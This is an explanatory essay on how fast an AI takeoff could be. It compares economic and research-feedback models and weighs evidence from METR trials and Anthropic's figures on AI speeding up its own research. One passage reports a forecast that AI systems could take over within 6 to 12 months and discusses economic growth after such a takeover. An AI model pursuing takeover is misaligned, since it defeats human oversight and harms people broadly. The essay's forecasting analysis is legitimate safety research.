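The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, measures the time between three milestones. An Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all of the project's human researchers obsolete. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This last definition needs a scale of ability on which one gap can be measured as twice another.

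Another common measure is how many years of ordinary progress fit into one. The size of "three years of AI progress in one year" depends on what counts as progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each year leading training runs use 4.5 times as much computing power, algorithms become 3 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training run add another factor of 3. Over three years, these gains multiply to about 66,000-fold, of which better training algorithms alone account for a factor of 27. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes 10 million AI workers becoming 270 million within a year, which is also a 27-fold increase.

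Here is an invented path on which the measures disagree.

| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | 0 |
| Automated Coder | 7 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 7.5 |
| Superintelligence, able to do all cognitive tasks | 8 |
| World output completes a four-year doubling | 17 |
| World output starts its first one-year doubling | 20 |

The step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year, which almost anyone would call fast. But the takeoff lasts eight years on Davidson's measure and is slow on Christiano's. Gradual AI progress can also count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's measure. If AI improved gradually over 20 years while governments banned most uses of it, then lifted the ban, output might double in a year without a four-year doubling first.

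### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. One of his arguments was that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans have built cities and rockets.

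Yudkowsky also argued that once an AI system improves its own design, only a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns would keep progress at a pace people could follow. The growth equation suggests that the rate need not be so finely tuned. If the first doubling of capability takes a year, ten doublings take between about 5 and 20 years for any growth exponent from 0.8 to 1.25. This range of exponents is fairly wide and includes several estimates for AI software. Yudkowsky could answer that machines think much faster than people, so the first doubling might take a day, and all the later times would shrink in proportion.

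Hanson thought that intelligence consisted of many skills and pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight supplied most of the gain. Firms buy, copy and license each other's improvements and hire each other's staff. A team that found a better method would therefore gain an edge, but it would not outgrow the rest of the world combined. Farming and industry had also spread before their first adopters could take over everything.

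Hanson's sequence of eras implies a world economy that doubles every week or two, though he is often grouped with those who expect a slow takeoff. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen in one place.

Recent experience fits Hanson's view that ideas leak fairly well. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. But a short lag matters more when progress is fast. If AI research sped up tenfold and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at the old pace.

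Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world very quickly, but expects the change to be continuous. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at AI research, someone will build and use one that is mediocre at it, so the world will already be changing rapidly when the excellent system arrives. In response to the chimpanzee argument, he says that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful.

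Continuous progress in AI can still cause a sudden jump in its effects, because in the weak-link model most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. If AI automated those tasks within a few months, the jump might look much like what Yudkowsky described, even though each new AI model was only slightly better than the one before.

In one test of their views, in early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it is weak evidence about whether one system could get far ahead of all the others.

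According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would soon be very rapid and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This prediction is compatible with continuous progress, since weaker AI systems are already helping with research, but it fits less well with his output test. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so the takeoff would count as fast if output doubled in a year soon after an AI takeover.

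### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the dispute into one expression:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Jones's equation is a special case, with $L^{\lambda}$ as the effort and $A^{\beta-1}$ as the difficulty. When $\beta$ is 1, each further unit of technology is as hard to add as the last. If effort also grows in proportion to technology, technology grows exponentially.

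Bostrom gave reasons to expect sudden changes in both quantities. Effort could surge once the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself, a point he called the crossover. Difficulty could drop if the last missing piece of software arrived when there were already plenty of computers to run it. But the ratio doesn't specify how effort or difficulty changes, so it is compatible with any takeoff speed, and people who use it still have to supply the numbers they disagree about.

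Bostrom's labels also differ from current ones. He defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. 80,000 Hours describes "faster" takeoffs, in which an intelligence explosion takes 3 to 12 months, and "slower" takeoffs of 5 to 20 years. Bostrom would call most of this range moderate.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson's 2023 model, which he built at Open Philanthropy, starts with an estimate, based on comparisons with the human brain, of the computing power needed to train an AI system that can do every cognitive task. As effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises towards that level, AI can do more tasks. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute.

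The length of the takeoff is this gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of 10,000 takes four years. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the same gap takes 2.7 years and a gap of 100 takes 1.4. The speed also rises during the takeoff, because AI takes over part of the research on software and chips and because investors put more money into AI. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance of less than a year.

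Developers have since increased computing power and improved algorithms faster than he expected. AI Futures Project reports that the model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. No experiment has yet shown how much more computing power separates an AI system that can do a fifth of cognitive work from one that can do all of it, so the size of that gap remains a guess.

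### The first year after automation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts near the end point of the earlier one, with AI already doing all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

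A simplified version shows how the first two inputs interact. The table gives the number of years of ordinary software progress that would occur in the first year after automation, assuming software normally improves threefold a year, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and there is no ceiling.

| Initial speed-up | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 times | 3.1 | 4 | 5.3 |
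| 8 times | 5.1 | 8 | 19 |

With a fourfold speed-up, three years of progress fit into one even if $r$ is 0.8 and progress is already slowing down. The value of $r$ makes little difference to the first year when the initial speed-up is small, but it matters a great deal when the speed-up is eightfold, because software has time to double many more times. Whether the next year will be chaotic therefore depends first on the initial speed-up, while where the process ends depends on $r$ and the limits to progress.

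### Investment and robots in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE models the whole economy, in which society chooses how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips and research. As effective compute rises, AI automates more tasks and output grows. With median parameters, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours uses GATE as its example of a slower takeoff, in which chips and robots drive a gradual acceleration and better algorithms contribute little.

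Growth in such a world could still be very fast by ordinary standards. 80,000 Hours reports a separate result from Epoch AI that economic output would grow by 30% a year if companies could make a general-purpose robot for less than $10,000. Christiano's four-year doubling could happen before growth reached that rate.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model predicts when coding will be fully automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It then adjusts for changes in the growth of computing power and for AI's contribution to research. Once coding is fully automated, takeoff speed in the model depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results.

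In the model, better taste can speed up progress even when computing power is scarce. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and 2 of them lead to an improvement. Writing the code faster hardly helps, because the chips are already busy. If AI chooses better experiments and 4 succeed, progress doubles on the same chips. The number of successes can't rise above 100 a month, but each one could also bring a larger improvement.

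In the fastest simulations, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, so better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability take less time than the last. This is the same balance as between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, with better choices in place of more researchers. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available.

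In December 2025, the model with Eli Lifland's parameters gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland, one of its developers, raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chipmaking and the wider economy. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the parameters are intuitive guesses.

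The December model predicted fully automated coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added estimates based on AI's current contribution to research and on AI revenue, and combined the results in a weighted average.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI was already speeding up the company's progress considerably.

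Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They must therefore expect that system to follow a Superhuman AI Researcher in less than a year in many cases. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extrapolates the same evidence to superintelligence within a year, but calls this extrapolation naive and says it holds only if the acceleration compounds. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

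### The models compared

| | Davidson, 2023 | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | GATE, 2025 | AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | computing power needed for human-level AI; spending | initial speed-up; returns; distance to limits | computing power needed for full automation; investment | trend in task length; research taste; computing power |
| Feedback loops | software, chips and spending | software | economic output, chips and software | software, with the supply of chips forecast separately |
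| Returns to software research, $r$ | above 1 | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 1.25 | no single value; gains in taste against harder ideas |
| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | about 0.67 between tasks | none, since AI does every task | 0.61 between tasks | low between coding and experiments |
| Main source of delay | limits on how fast spending grows | none in the basic model | cost of investing quickly | limited computing power for experiments |
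| Speed | about 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | about 60% chance of 3 years' progress in under 1 year | 5 to 20 years for the wider acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours | 60% chance of under 3 years from Automated Coder to superintelligence (Lifland, December 2025) |

The speeds in the last row describe different processes. Davidson and Houlden's model has almost the same returns to software research as GATE, but it often leads to a fast takeoff, while GATE is a standard example of a slow one. Davidson and Houlden's model starts after AI has automated AI research and tracks only software, whereas the figure for GATE includes the years in which companies build chips and robots. A world could follow Davidson and Houlden's path inside AI companies and something like GATE's path outside them.

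### Which assumption matters most?

Two forecasters may disagree about takeoff speed because they measure it differently or because they disagree about the facts, such as how much research a company can do without more chips. One way to tell which is to imagine giving them both a complete record of the next 30 years. If they would still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast, they are measuring different things.

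The rate of efficiency progress is the factual disagreement that matters most in Tadepalli's model of a software intelligence explosion, accounting for 45% of the uncertainty. The growth rate of research staff accounts for 11%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks for 2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs. For example, slow growth in research staff matters most when efficiency progress is close to the threshold.

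The 2% is surprising, given how much economists argue about weak links. But in this model, AI usually takes over new tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling on research, so the ceiling's exact height rarely decides the outcome. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which can be decisive in Whitfill and Wu's model. A sensitivity analysis can't rank assumptions that its model omits, and one of those may be the largest source of uncertainty.

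Which inputs matter most also depends on how takeoff speed is measured. The initial speed-up matters most when the measure is how many years' worth of progress happen in the first year after automation. The gap in effective compute matters most for Davidson's 20% to 100% measure, since halving the gap in orders of magnitude halves the time at a given pace. The result of Christiano's test depends a lot on how quickly people use the technology.

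### Adoption as the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made adoption central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades because organisations have to change how they work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice.

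The same AI could produce a slow or fast takeoff depending on how quickly it is adopted. Suppose superintelligence arrived overnight and would eventually raise world output tenfold. If adoption spread the gain evenly over 20 years, output would grow by about 12% a year and would not double within any four-year period. Over ten years, output would grow by about 26% a year, and the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. Over three years, output would more than double each year, and the takeoff would be fast.

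80,000 Hours expects AI to be adopted faster than earlier technologies, because digital workers could fill existing jobs without firms having to reorganise around a new machine. This is plausible for a remote programmer or an accountant, but less convincing for a hospital or a railway, where somebody has to accept legal responsibility for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is partly about what to measure, since capabilities could take off inside AI companies while most workplaces barely changed. But they also claim that AI systems can learn much of what they need only through use in the real world, just as self-driving cars have to gather experience on the roads. If that is also true of AI research, slow adoption elsewhere would hold back the feedback loop.

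### How likely is an explosion?

People from both traditions wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek, and Davidson. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. They think one is possible and warrants urgent preparation, but give no probability.

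They take the limited estimates of $r$ to suggest that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion, but they find the evidence on computing power mixed.

A shortage of training data may slow progress in some fields much more than in others. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research has some of the same advantage, but biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments.

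For tasks that resist automation, Chan and colleagues rely on the economic model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which they call indirect evidence. They found no direct evidence on how far training runs and other slow processes would limit the pace. They conclude that the route to an explosion is coherent and consistent with what is known. They judged that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

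This supports taking the possibility of an explosion seriously, but it doesn't make one the most likely outcome. An explosion has to get past all five obstacles. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past them all would be 33%. The true chances may be higher or lower, and they are probably not independent. For instance, AI that is very good at choosing experiments would ease the shortages of both computing power and data.

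According to 80,000 Hours' summary of surveys, experts see a 40% to 60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of matching them. The two figures are compatible if many experts expect the feedback to work but to take longer than two years.

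## How strong the feedback in AI research is now

Chan and colleagues judged that AI's productivity gains were still too small for an explosion. In the same month, September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calculation of how large the gains would have to be. They start from their total elasticity, which must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration, and rearrange it into a product:

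$$r \times u \times m > 1$$

- $r$ is the returns to research, as in the earlier models.
- $u$ is the effect of AI capability on research effort, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable.
- $m$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, or how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Because these quantities multiply, a value near zero for any one of them breaks the loop, however large the others are.

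Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. One point is a small step, about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For $m$ they use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product exceeds 1 if $u$ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

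At exactly that value, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency doubling at the same pace.

Nobody has measured $u$ directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a poll in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency brings only 48% more research effort, and the product is about 0.56.

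Even 9% is probably too high as an average. The staff were estimating their own output and may have overstated the gain. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to 4%. People are also only one input to research. If they account for a third of the total input, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. The poll was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not match the fourfold gain.

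However, the current value could be higher than the average if the effect has grown recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the current value would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

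### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the part of capability growth that extra training compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. The estimates depend on which stages of training are included and on the size of the models.

For pretraining, the first and largest stage, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Estimates that also cover later training are higher, at 3.5-fold a year from Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and tenfold from Ho in 2026. The table shows how each rate changes the threshold if research input triples every year and $m$ stays at 6.5.

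| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | $r$ | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ widely. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power they used to train their models, because outside estimates have been poor since 2024.

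The higher estimates may include gains that came from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers can filter their pretraining text well only once, but they can keep buying or building new tasks for models to practise on. If much of the tenfold gain came from such spending, that spending should count as research input, and $r$ is lower than the table suggests.

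Research input is somewhat easier to track. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though this count includes people who do no research. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a third of research spending goes to staff, whose number doubles each year, and the rest goes to chips, total input grows 2.8-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

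That calculation leaves out the computing power that companies use to run AI on research tasks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company publishes how much compute it uses to run AI on research. If the amount is already large, research input is growing by much more than threefold, and the same algorithmic progress implies lower returns to that input.

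Gundlach's results also cast doubt on the value of $m$. Cunningham and colleagues derive 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. That assumption fails if new algorithms help only in larger training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With both at 10, capability is 100. If researchers then improve the algorithms a hundredfold on the same chips, capability stays at 100, so the feedback loop stops.

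On the other hand, developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept buying more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university researchers already do.

### Trials with programmers and researchers

The most reliable way to measure AI's effect on research is to randomize which people can use it, or which tasks they can use it for. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers' estimates of how AI affected their working time were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points.

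METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

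These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Working time was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

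Comparing two AI models is a better way to estimate $u$. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If that applied to all of AI research, it would meet the 15% threshold as long as Fable 5 is less than about four index points ahead of Opus 4.6. But AI should help most on tasks with a clear score, so the gain across all research is likely to be smaller.

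Surveys report larger speedups from AI than trials do, partly because respondents confuse speed with value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to run her usual weekly experiment in four days and spends the fifth building a dashboard that would have taken her two weeks without AI. She has done three weeks' work in one, but if the dashboard is of little use, her research has advanced only slightly faster.

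METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had affected their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trials. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

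AI agents working alone seem to run into diminishing returns sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had been improving the same program at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. This result comes from a single run on one task. If other research is similar, running more copies of an agent would add little until a more capable model arrived.

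### Figures from inside the laboratories

AI companies know more about their own research than anyone else does, and Anthropic has published the most about it. Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last comes from an index it introduced in September.

| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | Main weakness as a measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
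| More than 80% of code | lines added to the company's codebase in May 2026 that it can attribute to Claude | writing code is only part of research |
| 8 times as much code | lines per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | counts quantity, not quality |
| 4 times the output | median answer from 130 research staff in March 2026 | self-reported |
| 52-fold speed-up | how much faster Mythos Preview made a small training program run in April 2026 | depends on how inefficient the original program was |
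| 26% of research work | work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, August 2026 | Claude does the rating |

Anthropic acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The 52-fold speed-up is more useful as a comparison, since an earlier Claude model achieved about 3-fold on the same task in May 2025 and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

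Writing code faster speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back. If researchers spend 30% of their time on code and that part becomes eight times as fast, their work as a whole becomes 1.36 times as fast. The extra code also has to be reviewed, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved four years of labour only if someone would otherwise have spent that long on them.

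The index of AI-led work uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

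Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it grouped into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the level. Human raters might have distinguished collaborating from leading differently.

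Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't measure speed, because a task can move from a person to Claude without getting done any sooner. The ceiling formula for weak links implies that total research effort could grow at most 1.8-fold if machines did 26% of research tasks in unlimited amounts and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, which matters in takeoff models where research taste drives the acceleration. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

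Anthropic has a financial interest in how people read these figures. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the June report. Evidence that its models improve themselves could attract investors. In the report, Anthropic also argued for having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and the figures support that argument too. These interests don't make the figures false, but outsiders have few ways to check them. *When AI Builds AI*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

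### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's training records, staffing data and results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

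The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, and very little came from working autonomously.

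The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clearer with the unreleased models, which raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before.

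The estimate may be too high, because the index consists of tasks with checkable answers, which developers can train for directly, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

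Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and it is more recent than the poll behind the 9% estimate. It also surprised some forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

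### Fast progress below the threshold

A doubled pace might seem to prove that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but feedback well below the threshold can also double the rate of progress. If the elasticities are constant and chips and staff keep growing at their old rates, Cunningham and colleagues' model implies that capability growth eventually settles at

$$\text{growth with feedback} = \frac{\text{growth without feedback}}{1 - r \times u \times m}$$

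If the product is 0.5, each point of capability from new chips or staff adds another half point through better research, which adds another quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Growth doubles and then stays at the higher rate. At 0.56, the value implied by a 9% gain per point, growth rises to 2.3 times its original rate. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore close to what the model predicts when feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

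The doubled pace is also consistent with stronger feedback. These are long-run values, and companies have used capable AI agents for less than two years. If the product has recently risen above 1, a doubled pace could be an early stage of much faster progress. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, we can't tell the two cases apart from the trend alone while chips and staff are still growing quickly.

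AI would improve quickly even without feedback. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds 6.5 index points, so compute growth alone adds about 10 points a year.

Trends from outside the companies are no easier to interpret. Anthropic notes that the length of tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In its three examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, another model managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and a third managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The doubling time in these examples rose from 2.7 months in the first year to four months in the second, so progress slowed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much an apparent acceleration can depend on the choice of starting point.

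### Measurements that would help

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and publish. The most useful data would distinguish $r$, $u$ and $m$ from one another and from the growth in chips and staff.

- The computing power used to train each model since 2024 would allow better estimates of algorithmic progress. Testing new algorithms at several sizes would show how much of that progress needs larger training runs.
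- Research spending, broken down into staff, experiments and the running of AI on research tasks, would show how fast total input is growing. Companies could also separate researchers from other employees.
- Randomised comparisons of successive models on real research projects would measure $u$. METR's pilot shows that this is practical, though it covered only one narrow task.
- Companies could run the randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed, varying labour as well as computing power. AI labour would make this cheaper than hiring people. Cheaper still, they could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
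- A record of which technical advances came from AI, and how much each one improved the final model, would be more informative than counting lines of code.

METR recommends that companies survey managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking individuals how much faster they feel. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Companies could share the most sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors, which would meet part of Anthropic's objection to publishing them. Repeating the same measurements with each new model would matter more than making any one of them exact. Current estimates are too uncertain to show whether the product is 0.3 or 1.2, but a consistent series could show whether it is rising.
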